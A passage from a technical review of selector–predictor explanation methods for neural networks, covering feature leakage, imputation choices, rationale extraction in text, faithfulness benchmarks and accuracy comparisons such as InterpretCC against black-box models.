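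The order in which SUWR reveals features is also informative. On Syn6, it learned to start with X11, which determines which features to reveal next. In one image of a 3, the predictor could not distinguish between 3 and 8 after the first three patches, but chose 3 after a blank fourth patch was revealed. When Oosterhuis and colleagues filled that patch with grey, the prediction changed to 8.

The explanations can still be surprising. SUWR recognised a bag from three patches at its edges and an empty one above it. The guarantee means that the prediction is based on those patches, but people may not consider them good evidence.

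SUWR also takes more computation because the selector runs again after each step. The digit experiments allowed up to 50 steps per image. Revealing several features at once reduces the number of steps but makes each decision coarser.

### Hide&Seek: making the mask hard to see

Hide&Seek keeps joint training but changes the predictor's input. It blends each feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the training data, so a hidden X11 looks like an ordinary X11 value.

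Replacing hidden features with random draws spoils the code that INVASE appears to have learned on Syn4, which keeps X11 when it is negative and hides it when it is positive. If zero replaces a hidden X11, the predictor can treat every zero as "positive" without error. With random draws, half the positive cases receive a negative replacement. One in three of the negative values that reach the predictor then comes from a positive case, and the predictor applies the wrong formula to those cases. Hiding X11 therefore raises the error, so training pushes the selector to keep it.

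On Syn4 to Syn6, Hide&Seek and REAL-X each had a median switch accuracy (the share of cases in which the method kept X11) of 100%, compared with 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, with a false discovery rate of 3% to 4%. It also predicted the labels better than the other three methods, using a much smaller network.

A method can have high switch accuracy and still leak. TabNet kept X11 in 99.7% of the Syn4 cases in the table above, yet it leaked most blatantly on the ten bits. Ellinson and colleagues did not compare Hide&Seek with SUWR.

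Their theoretical argument covers an idealised version of the method. It assumes that every mask value is 0 or 1 and that the replacements come from the conditional distribution, which means that they fit the values of the kept features. The blended input would then have the same distribution as real inputs, and the predictor could not tell the two apart. The working version departs from this in two ways:

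- **Its masks take values between 0 and 1.** In the synthetic data, blending a feature half and half with an independent draw cuts its variance from 1 to 0.5, so partly hidden features are closer to zero on average than real ones.
- **It draws each replacement separately.** This makes no difference when features are independent, as in Syn1 to Syn6. When they are correlated, the blend can contain combinations that never occur in real data, such as a tiny March bill between two huge ones, and a predictor could learn to recognise them.

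The idealised argument also wrongly treats the set of kept features as fixed, when the selector chooses it after reading the whole input. Suppose the input has two features, the unrelated coin tosses a and c, and the label is c. The selector always hides c and keeps a only when a matches c. When a is hidden, its random replacement matches c half the time. The value that the predictor receives for a therefore matches the label in 75% of cases, although a has nothing to do with the label.

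Such a code is inefficient, because keeping c itself would remove the error completely and would be the better choice at any reasonable penalty. But where a label depends on many features, a few such signals might replace them all. Ellinson and colleagues recognise the underlying problem when they test knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations. They note that the mathematical guarantee for knockoffs fails when the choice of features depends on the data.

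Knockoffs did not improve Hide&Seek's results over separate draws, even though they should have come closer to the ideal. On Syn6, the method found 89% of the relevant features with knockoffs and 98% with separate draws. Separate draws also worked better on correlated data.

### Mixed results on correlated data

To test the effect of correlation, Ellinson and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiments with every pair of features equally correlated, at levels from 0 to 0.9. Hide&Seek selected features better than the other methods at every level and kept the switch feature, X11, in at least 99.4% of cases, averaged over the three functions. These figures come from one run per setting. INVASE's switch accuracy ranged from 6% to 84%, which suggests that single runs can vary a lot.

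A harder test used real records of 30,000 credit card customers, with 23 features such as monthly bills and payments. Ellinson and colleagues generated artificial labels from these features with the formulas of Syn1 to Syn6, using age as the switch feature, so the correct answers were known. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, the medians of 20 runs:

| | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
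| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Syn6 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek did best on the three functions with a switch feature, where leakage matters most. Even there, 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 3% to 4% on independent features.

On Syn2, INVASE selected exactly the relevant features, while Hide&Seek missed a third of them. If the features are numbered in the order Ellinson and colleagues list them, Syn2 depends on four consecutive monthly bills, which are nearly interchangeable. Hide&Seek still predicted the labels better, with an AUC of 0.885 against INVASE's 0.863. Someone choosing between the two methods by AUC would have picked the one with the worse explanations.

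Hide&Seek's lead also shrinks when there are many irrelevant features. With 89 columns of noise added, it beat INVASE on Syn4 (66 against 53) and Syn5 (77 against 63), but lost on Syn6 (70 against 84). Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90% of the features, raised the three scores to 73, 79 and 75.

### What to put in place of a hidden feature

All these methods have to put something in the place of a hidden feature. Suppose an explanation keeps a customer's April bill of 5,000 and hides the bills for February and March. The predictor might receive any of these instead:

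| Replacement | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Averages over all customers | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| A separate random draw for each month | 9,000 | 200 |
| Both values from one other customer | 800 | 850 |
| Draws that fit the April bill | 4,700 | 5,100 |

A jointly trained predictor can recognise averages as easily as zeros, and the two are identical if every feature has been rescaled to have an average of zero, as is common. Values from a single other customer are plausible together but may not fit the April bill. Only the method in the last row produces values consistent with everything the explanation shows, and it requires a second model that can generate realistic values.

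REAL-X can safely replace hidden features with a constant, since its predictor trains on random masks and learns no code from them. But a constant makes the predictor's task harder, because it can require sudden jumps in the output, which neural networks are poor at learning. For example, if zero stands for a hidden X11 in Syn4, the predictor should use Syn1's rule when X11 is −0.01, Syn2's rule when it is 0.01, and an average of the two when the input is exactly 0.

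Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant outside the range of the data, so that it can't be confused with a real value, although their own experiments used zero. Senetaire and colleagues tested constants from −10 to 9 on Syn6, both with joint training and with a predictor trained on random masks as in REAL-X. Constants near the middle of the data gave the best accuracy and selection, and both deteriorated sharply below −1 or above 1, so the recommended choice was clearly worse in this experiment.

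However, no constant was best everywhere. Senetaire and colleagues also placed a handwritten digit and a garment image side by side in random order, with the digit as the label. Any garment pixel the selector keeps is therefore an error. With a predictor trained on random masks and pixel values between 0 and 1, the best constant was 3, and zero did poorly. With a constant of −1, the selector chose pixels that traced the digit's shape in both panels, so training on random masks evidently didn't stop the mask from carrying information.

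Senetaire and colleagues prefer multiple imputation, a technique from the statistics of missing data. It fills in the hidden features with random draws, ideally ones that fit the kept features, and averages the model's predictions over these draws. Their simplest scheme ignores the kept features and fills in the hidden pixels from a random image in the validation set, which is held back from training. Another sorts images into clusters and fills in the hidden pixels from a random validation image in the cluster closest to the visible pixels. Others fit a mixture of probability distributions or train a separate generative network.

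When the selector kept about 10% of each paired picture, roughly the share that the digit's strokes occupy, it kept fewer garment pixels with multiple imputation than with either zeros or REAL-X's approach, and accuracy remained high. On Syn4 to Syn6, multiple imputation selected X11 as soon as the allowed number of features was large enough. The draws there were exact because the features are independent, so their dependence did not have to be modeled.

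The replacement made little difference for photographs of faces, where the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. In this experiment, Senetaire and colleagues had trained the predictor before the selector, even for the versions with constants, so joint training could not produce a code between the two networks.

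## Selecting words in text

Text researchers developed the selector–predictor design separately, two years before L2X. They call the selected words a rationale. Text suits the design because people can read a rationale without training and can mark the words they would have chosen, so researchers can compare the two selections.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the approach. Its selector, which text researchers usually call the generator, reads a whole review and picks some words. The predictor then estimates the rating from those words alone. Later papers describe the training as a cooperative game, because both networks adjust to lower the same loss.

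### A game for two networks

Nobody tells the selector which words are right. It learns only from this loss:

loss = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × number of selected words + λ₂ × number of switches.

A switch is a point where the text passes from an unselected word to a selected one, or back. The last term discourages selecting scattered words, which are hard to read. Suppose the penalty per word, λ₁, is 0.0003 and the penalty per switch, λ₂, is 0.0006, as in some of Lei and colleagues' experiments. Selecting the six-word phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from the middle of a review adds 0.0018 for the words and 0.0012 for two switches, or 0.003 in total. Selecting six isolated words creates twelve switches and adds 0.009. This is about the same as the average squared error of a network that reads the full text (0.0087), so the selector will rarely pick scattered words.

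Lei and colleagues drew masks at random and used the score-function estimator, as INVASE did later. They tested their method on reviews from a beer website, whose users rate a beer's look, smell and palate separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a selector could choose praise of the look to predict the rating for smell. To prevent this, they trained on reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

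Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the noisy gradient estimates. Their selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, for each word, and the program turns them into a mask value in three steps:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
2. Stretch the result to run from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1, for example with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
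3. Cut t off at 0 and 1.

If a and b are both 0.5, then u = 0.1 gives a mask value of exactly 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.575 and u = 0.9 gives exactly 1. The mask hides the word completely in 16% of draws, keeps it whole in 21% and keeps part of it in the rest. As with LSPIN's noisy gates, ordinary gradient descent works, and the program can calculate the expected number of selected words.

This also removes the need to guess λ. The user sets a target share of the text, such as 10%, and during training the program raises the penalty when the selector keeps more than that and lowers it when the selector keeps less. When Bastings and colleagues tried this with Lei and colleagues' random masks, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

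In about a thousand beer reviews, people had marked the sentences that discuss each aspect. The next table gives the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect. All three methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for look and 7% for smell and palate.

| | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
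| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These scores measure plausibility. A word counts as correct if it comes from the right sentence, whatever the predictor learned from it.

### FRESH divides the work among three models

Joint training was unreliable even with these improvements. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that both games tended to select either the whole text or nothing. On short film-review sentences, the F1 score of Lei and colleagues' predictor ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five runs that differed only in their random starting point. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed FRESH, which trains its models one after another:

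1. A support model learns to classify full texts. The program then scores each word's importance to this model, using attention weights, gradients or a post-hoc method such as LIME.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a rationale. It can take the highest-scoring words, say the top 20%, or the unbroken passage with the highest total. It can be a simple rule like these or a trained network.
3. A new classifier trains on the extracted words alone and makes the official prediction.

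The corresponding F1 scores for FRESH with attention weights ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82.

The guarantee concerns the third model, which receives only the rationale and so can't have used any other words, even if the importance scores describe the support model badly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not explain why the extractor chose those words or how the classifier uses them.

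Leakage is also still possible in FRESH. The selector can't adapt to the final classifier, so the two can't learn a code together, but the support model predicts the label from the whole text, and its word scores may depend on that prediction. It might score positive words highly in a review it classifies as positive, and negative words highly in one it classifies as negative. The final classifier could then learn to repeat the support model's prediction, as in the hypothetical model of Zheng and colleagues.

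### ERASER compares rationales with human ones

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven English datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each label. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking factual claims and reading reports of clinical trials. Average text length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or parts of words) across the datasets.

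ERASER measures agreement with the human rationales in several ways. Suppose a person marked eight words and a model selected six, five of which the person had also marked. The two selections cover nine different words, so the overlap is 5/9, or 0.56, which counts as a match because it exceeds one half. The F1 score for individual words is 0.71. Agreement between human annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

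Two further scores are meant to measure faithfulness. With m for the model's probability of the label it predicted from the full text,

comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = m(full text) − m(rationale alone).

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered should make the model less confident. It also has low sufficiency, because those words should be enough by themselves. Suppose a model gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a probability of 0.70 of being positive, and the rationale is "like" and "great". If the probability is 0.40 without these two words, comprehensiveness is 0.30. If it is 0.65 with only these two words, sufficiency is 0.05.

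DeYoung and colleagues scored several ways of ranking the words for one film-review classifier. They averaged both faithfulness scores over rationales of different lengths. They measured agreement with the words people marked by the area under a precision–recall curve, which is larger when those words rank above the others.

| Ranking by | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
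|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people. LIME did best on both faithfulness scores but agreed with people hardly more than a random order did.

DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for models that select words and then predict, because they considered those models faithful by construction. ERASER as they applied it therefore could not have detected leakage in those models. DeYoung and colleagues also found that agreement with human rationales can be almost unrelated to accuracy. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training Lei and colleagues' selector on human rationales raised its word-level F1 score from 0.38 to 0.69, but the predictor's score only rose from 0.90 to 0.92.

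Like every test that reruns a model on altered inputs, the two faithfulness scores can be exploited, and Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how easily in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. Their program passed complete texts to the original model, but assigned the predicted label full confidence for a rationale alone and zero confidence for a text without its rationale. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the accuracy on complete reviews. With the trick, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

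Hsia and colleagues also built two simple schemes that encode the label and still get the best possible scores on EVAL-X. This is hard to reconcile with the proof by Puli and colleagues that the explanations with the highest EVAL-X score never encode. The difference may arise because Puli and colleagues assume exact probabilities, while a real EVAL-X network only estimates them.

### Getting stuck on the wrong words

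The two networks can also settle on a poor rationale without any code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) explains this with a text of two sentences, the first more informative than the second. Suppose the selector happens to start by picking the second sentence, and the predictor learns to work with it. The prediction errors might then be as follows (the numbers are only an illustration):

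| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Training starts in the bottom right cell. If only the selector changes, the error doubles, because the predictor has not learned to use the first sentence. If only the predictor changes, it is fitted to a sentence that it does not receive. Neither network can improve alone, although both would do better in the top left cell, a problem researchers call interlocking.

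One remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives every word, weighted by the selector's scores, so that some information about the better sentence always reaches it. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) notes that A2R doesn't guarantee an escape from the trap and requires the user to tune how much the second predictor counts. REAL-X should avoid the trap, because a predictor that trains on random masks learns to use both sentences.

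*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) describes the same difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem and considers it worst for small networks. Dai and Goebel therefore have a small model learn from a larger, trained one. The small model keeps its own loss, but a second term penalises it when its selection probability for a word, or its predicted probability for a label, differs from the larger model's. The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the small model first copies rough preferences and later copies nearly yes-or-no choices.

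This improved the small models' predictions on film reviews and on two sets of photographs. Dai and Goebel used versions of BERT, a 2018 language network, for the reviews and similar networks for the photographs. But if the larger model's selections contain a code, the small model will learn that code too, and its accuracy will also rise.

### Correlations that the selector creates

In text, a code can look like a natural choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports that Lei and colleagues' game, trained to separate good beer reviews from bad ones, tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". A selector can use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a network that read the whole review. Comparing rationales with marked sentences would not necessarily expose such a code,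 because colour words usually appear in sentences about the beer's appearance, where they would count as correct.

The same paper proposed a third network that predicts the label from the words left out. The selector learns to make this prediction as hard as possible, so it has to include all the informative words. If the selector chose only colours, the third network could still use "delicious" to predict the label.

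*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the selector can create such correlations even when the data contain none. For example, full stops are about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, but if the selector picks them only from positive reviews, a full stop in the extract that the predictor receives always indicates a positive label. In one beer review, which Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the selector in the ordinary game picked only a full stop, and the predictor correctly predicted "positive".

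In a separate experiment, they removed accuracy from the selector's goal. It only had to select about 10% of each text, so its choices were more or less random. They then compared three sets of predictions about a beer's smell:

- A predictor that trained on the random fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a network trained on full texts.
- When the network trained on full texts received the same fragments, its accuracy was about 58%.
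- On new reviews, the predictor that had trained on fragments did much worse than on the training reviews.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns. The first conclusion is less certain, because the network trained on full texts had never received fragments, and unfamiliar inputs alone can greatly reduce accuracy, as Hooker and colleagues found with photographs. The predictor also failed on new reviews, whereas a genuine code, such as L2X's choice of pixels, works on new cases too. This suggests that the predictor had largely memorised the training fragments. There were about 30,000 of these, each about fourteen words long, so most were probably unique. The experiment does establish that high training accuracy is not evidence of an informative rationale. This matters during joint training, because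 the selector gets its feedback from the predictor and will keep selecting whatever the predictor has learned to recognise, including noise.

### An attacker that looks for meaningless patterns

Liu and colleagues' repair adds a third network, the attacker. It reads the same texts as the selector but picks words that lead the predictor to the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker only has to pick full stops from negative reviews. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will find little of it there. The program alternates between two steps:

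1. The attacker learns to pick words that the predictor misclassifies.
2. The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to give each label the same probability, 50% when there are two, whenever it receives the attacker's words.

Some negative reviews do contain real praise, so the attacker will sometimes pick informative words. By Liu and colleagues' calculation, the predictor still learns to treat praise as positive. If a phrase occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, the probability it assigns to "positive" settles at

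1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂).

This value is 0.90 for a phrase in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, and 0.75 for a phrase equally common in both.

The repair weakens the false correlation but does not remove it. A full stop is equally common in both kinds of review, so the correct probability is 0.50, but the formula still gives 0.75. The repair may still be enough to change which words the selector chooses. Before it, a full stop and real praise could both reduce the prediction error for a positive review to zero. Afterwards, the full stop leaves an error of 0.29 and the praise leaves 0.11, so selecting the praise gives the better prediction.

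In the ordinary game, the attacker usually succeeded in reversing the prediction. With the repair, it succeeded about half the time, as often as chance would allow. Agreement with human rationales also improved. These are word-level F1 scores out of 100, with about 10% of each text selected:

| | Ordinary game | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Beer: look | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer: smell | 63.7 | 66.6 |
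| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The scores also rose when the beer rationales were two or three times as long. Each figure comes from a single run, but an improvement in all twelve comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores are only indirect evidence about leakage, since a selector can pick from the words that people marked and still signal something through which ones it picks.

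More capable networks did not produce better rationales. Liu and colleagues also added the attacker to a method whose selector and predictor share a text-reading network. This method scored 57.7, 66.9 and 62.6 on the three beer tasks with small recurrent networks, but only 33.6, 40.5 and 33.3 with BERT.

### One network that classifies and selects

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) replaces the game between separate networks with a single transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In one pass over the full text, it outputs each label's probability and, for each label, a mask value between 0 and 1 for every word. A word's score also affects its neighbours' mask values, by an amount that shrinks with distance, so the masks tend to cover whole phrases.

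The network learns to classify from full texts, like any ordinary classifier. To train the masks, the program makes two altered copies of each text:

text with the rationale = m × word + (1 − m) × blank

text without the rationale = (1 − m) × word + m × blank.

Here m is the mask value, and "word" and "blank" stand for the lists of numbers that represent a word and an empty position. The same network then classifies both copies. The loss is low if the network predicts the correct label for the first copy and gives that label a low probability for the second. As in Hide&Seek, training needs no randomly drawn masks.

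The program uses this second pass only to improve the masks, not to train the network to classify the altered copies better. The classifier therefore can't learn a code from those copies or get stuck on a bad early selection. Sufficient subset training also runs one network twice but lacks this safeguard.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on film reviews and on abstracts of papers about invasive species, where the task is to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the probability of the correct label and averaged both over rationales of different lengths.

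| | Word-level F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | | | |
| Game with two networks | 0.449 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Game with three networks | 0.422 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| Shapley values | 0.390 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| Single transformer | 0.466 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
| **Invasion biology** | | | |
| Game with two networks | 0.286 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| Game with three networks | 0.296 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
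| Shapley values | 0.301 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| Single transformer | 0.362 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

The single transformer's word selections agreed best with people's and had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets, but their sufficiency on the abstracts was the worst of the four. The model also classified as well as an ordinary network, with F1 scores of 0.975 against 0.965 on reviews and 0.777 against 0.776 on abstracts. It produces the rationale in the same pass as the prediction, whereas computing Shapley values takes hundreds of passes. Training is slower because it requires a second pass and the masks take longer to learn than the labels.

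Its lead in comprehensiveness comes partly from its training loss, which rewards masks when removing the selected words lowers the probability of the correct label. Comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing. The two-network game does not train for this. A review often contains several phrases that reveal its verdict, and a length penalty favors selecting only some of them.

The single transformer also lacks the guarantee that made the game attractive, because its classifier reads every word. Brinner and Zarrieß say that word scores don't fully describe the model's reasoning. Their rationale is closer to a post-hoc explanation that the model has learned to produce quickly, and users have to test it.

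### Large language models

A large language model can quote the words that support its answer when asked. Liu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. With two worked examples in the prompt, its F1 scores on the three beer tasks were 15.7, 20.6 and 16.4. Further training on the labels, but not on rationales, raised them to 60.2, 59.8 and 50.4. The ordinary game with the attacker, which uses far smaller networks, scored 57.8, 66.6 and 62.0. On the hotel reviews, neither approach was consistently better.

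*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports on a related task in which language models judge whether a document is relevant to a search and mark the passages that justify the judgement. Both GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B tended to mark most of the right passages along with many unnecessary ones. Carefully chosen examples in the prompt made the selections more precise. Detailed step-by-step instructions seemed to make the models paraphrase the document instead of quoting it.

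These experiments measure plausibility, because they compare the quoted words with the ones that people chose. In Liu and colleagues' format, Llama writes the label first and the supporting words after it, with the whole review available throughout, so nothing makes the label depend on the quoted words. A user could get FRESH's guarantee by passing the quotation to a second model that has not read the review, but the first model could still choose its quotation to suit an answer it had already reached.

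## How accuracy compares with networks that read everything

If a predictor knew the exact probabilities, hiding features could never improve its predictions, because the full input contains all the information in any subset. The predictions would stay as good only if the hidden features added no information to the ones that remain. They would worsen most when many features each matter a little. If a label depends on the sum of twenty independent, equally important measurements, a mask that keeps five of them leaves out three quarters of the variation in that sum. Swamy and colleagues concede that feature gating would stop being sparse in such cases.

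Real networks have to learn from limited data, and then irrelevant features do harm, because the network finds chance patterns in them. Linear regression gives an idea of the size of the effect. With n cases and p independent Gaussian features, the expected squared error on new cases is the noise variance multiplied by roughly

1 + p/(n − p − 1).

With 100 cases and five relevant features, the factor is 1.05. Adding 45 irrelevant features raises it to 2.02, so removing them would almost halve the error. But a selector may not achieve the full reduction, because it has to learn from the same limited data which features to remove, and since it reads all of them, it can overfit too.

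Ellinson and colleagues saw such a benefit on the six synthetic functions. As they raised the penalty, Hide&Seek's AUC rose at first, presumably because the predictor received fewer irrelevant features.

### InterpretCC on eight datasets

Swamy and colleagues made the broadest comparison between a selector–predictor design and black boxes. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and trained each model with three random seeds. The table gives balanced accuracy for the four online courses and ordinary accuracy for the rest, in percent. The ± values are standard deviations over the three runs.

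| | Black box | Feature gating | Group routing | Top-two routing | Neural additive model | Self-explaining, features | Self-explaining, concepts | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 82.81 ± 2.61 | 90.75 ± 0.01 | 84.90 ± 7.59 | 83.08 | 85.20 | 71.70 | 81.50 | – |
| Geomatics | 72.96 ± 1.59 | 71.92 ± 0.01 | 81.58 ± 0.57 | 80.44 | 65.12 | 57.90 | 70.90 | – |
| Household water | 73.93 ± 3.76 | 82.89 ± 0.04 | 78.34 ± 0.95 | 72.59 | 73.11 | 68.63 | 75.10 | – |
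| African cities | 74.90 ± 5.28 | 77.80 ± 0.01 | 72.08 ± 3.71 | 71.43 | 71.39 | 74.37 | 69.99 | – |
| Breast cancer | 89.70 ± 1.05 | 78.19 ± 3.54 | 94.85 ± 1.25 | 84.66 | 88.77 | 80.52 | 85.26 | – |
| AG News (articles) | 89.93 ± 3.32 | 85.72 ± 5.31 | 90.35 ± 1.07 | 87.25 | – | – | – | 88.73 |
| Film reviews | 91.12 ± 2.03 | 88.21 ± 3.41 | 91.75 ± 1.86 | 92.98 | – | – | – | 82.05 |
| Synthetic | 86.67 ± 0.31 | 89.51 ± 0.51 | 89.47 ± 2.89 | 90.83 | 87.85 | 83.67 | 84.67 | – |

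Feature gating averaged 83.1 over the eight datasets, against 82.8 for the black box. It scored almost eight points higher than the black box on the signal processing course, but more than eleven points lower on breast cancer. Group routing averaged 85.4 and beat the black box on seven of the eight datasets.

Swamy and colleagues think that using few features per case reduces noise, and that sensible groups stop the experts from learning correlations that don't hold for new cases. They suspect that the breast cancer task needs more than the roughly twelve of thirty features that feature gating kept. The group routing result fits this explanation, because each expert receives all ten features in its group.

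InterpretCC also did better on average than the other interpretable designs. On the six datasets without text, feature gating was 3.3 points ahead of the neural additive model and 9.0 ahead of the feature-based self-explaining network. But on the breast cancer dataset, the additive model beat feature gating by more than ten points. Swamy and colleagues still count the two as comparable because the additive model's results varied widely between runs.

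### Parity in 15 of 16 comparisons

Swamy and colleagues report that InterpretCC matched or exceeded the black box in 15 of 16 comparisons (two designs on eight datasets). A comparison counts as a match if the 95% confidence intervals overlap. By this standard, InterpretCC was significantly better in five comparisons, comparable in ten and worse in one, which tested feature gating on the breast cancer dataset.

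Two models' intervals can overlap just because the experiment was too small to tell the models apart, so overlap does not show that they are equally good. On AG News, feature gating counts as matching the black box even though its average error rate was 14.3%, against 10.1% for the black box, or about 126 more mistakes on the 3,000 test articles.

With only three runs, the intervals are very wide. The usual 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, so for the black box on the African cities course it would be 75 ± 13. A model could score ten points lower and still fall within that interval. Swamy and colleagues seem to have used a narrower interval, because with the usual one, two of their five significant gains (feature gating on household water and group routing on breast cancer) would no longer be significant. Counting how often each model had the higher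 average is more informative. InterpretCC's average was above the black box's in eleven comparisons and below it in five.

The standard deviations for feature gating on the courses are also suspiciously small. Geomatics had 452 students, so about 45 were in the test set, and changing one prediction moves balanced accuracy by about two points. That is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. If the published figures are fractions instead of percentages, the true standard deviations are one to four points.

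Small test sets also add uncertainty. The breast cancer data cover 569 patients, with about 57 used for testing, so each test patient accounts for 1.75 percentage points of accuracy. Group routing's gain of 5.2 points corresponds to three patients, and feature gating's loss to between six and seven. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the random choice of test patients can shift the result by eight points in either direction. If the three runs shared one test set, their standard deviation doesn't include this variation.

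The black boxes were also simple networks, which Swamy and colleagues took from earlier research so that any difference would come from the interpretable design. They used a BiLSTM (a type of recurrent network) for the courses and DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) for text. Using simple networks is a fair way to measure the effect of adding a selector, but it doesn't show that InterpretCC can match the best available model. For text, the networks differed in size, because group routing used ten DistilBERT experts for each task and the black box was a single DistilBERT.

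### The choice of grouping

For the courses, the group routing column contains the best of three groupings: by research paper, by learning pattern, or by GPT-4.

| | Black box | By paper | By pattern | By GPT-4 | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 82.81 | 82.37 | 82.29 | 84.90 | 84.90 |
| Geomatics | 72.96 | 69.64 | 81.58 | 81.19 | 81.58 |
| Household water | 73.93 | 78.34 | 72.34 | 75.12 | 78.34 |
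| African cities | 74.90 | 69.88 | 72.08 | 70.98 | 72.08 |
| Average | 76.15 | 75.06 | 77.07 | 78.05 | 79.23 |

These averages are calculated from the rows. Swamy and colleagues report averages half a point higher for the black box and for the groupings by paper and by pattern.

Group routing is 3.1 points ahead of the black box when the best grouping is picked for each course. With one grouping chosen beforehand, it would have been between 1.1 points behind and 1.9 points ahead. Picking the best grouping after seeing the results also favours lucky runs, so the gain would probably be smaller for a new group of students.

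No grouping was the most accurate on every course, but GPT-4's had the highest average accuracy and beat the black-box model on three of the four. A teacher without a theory of learning could therefore start from a grouping like this without an obvious loss of accuracy.

### Balanced accuracy and the cutoff

The gain on the signal processing course also depends on the measure. Only 23% of its students passed, so a model that predicts failure for everyone is right 77% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Balanced accuracy depends heavily on the probability threshold at which a model switches from "fail" to "pass", while AUC measures only how well the model ranks passing students above failing ones, whatever that threshold is.

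The experiment that varied feature gating's penalty on this course recorded all three measures. These are the results after four weeks:

| | Features kept | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 97 | 83.5% | 65.3% | 0.858 |
| Constant penalty, 0.00001 | 8.5 | 79.0% | 71.1% | 0.817 |
| Constant penalty, 0.0001 | 2.2 | 76.3% | 74.8% | 0.784 |
| Gradually rising penalty | 13.3 | 76.8% | 77.0% | 0.823 |

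Every sparse model had a higher balanced accuracy than the black box and a lower AUC. With about two features per student, balanced accuracy rose by 9.5 points, although the model was clearly worse at ranking students. A lower cutoff for predicting a pass might have given the black box the same improvement without hiding any features. Swamy and colleagues report only balanced accuracy for the courses in their main comparison, so a change of cutoff might also have produced part of the rise from 82.81 to 90.75.

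### How leakage inflates accuracy

L2X lost only 1.8 points of accuracy on handwritten digits when it kept a single pixel, because the pixel's position revealed the digit. Such leakage can occur to a lesser degree in any selector–predictor model. Without it, the predictor can at best estimate p(y | x_S) from the selected features S. If the predictor can also use the fact that the selector chose S, its accuracy can approach that of a network that reads everything, because the selector is itself such a network. High accuracy with few features may therefore mean that these features are sufficient, or that the selector has done part of the predicting.

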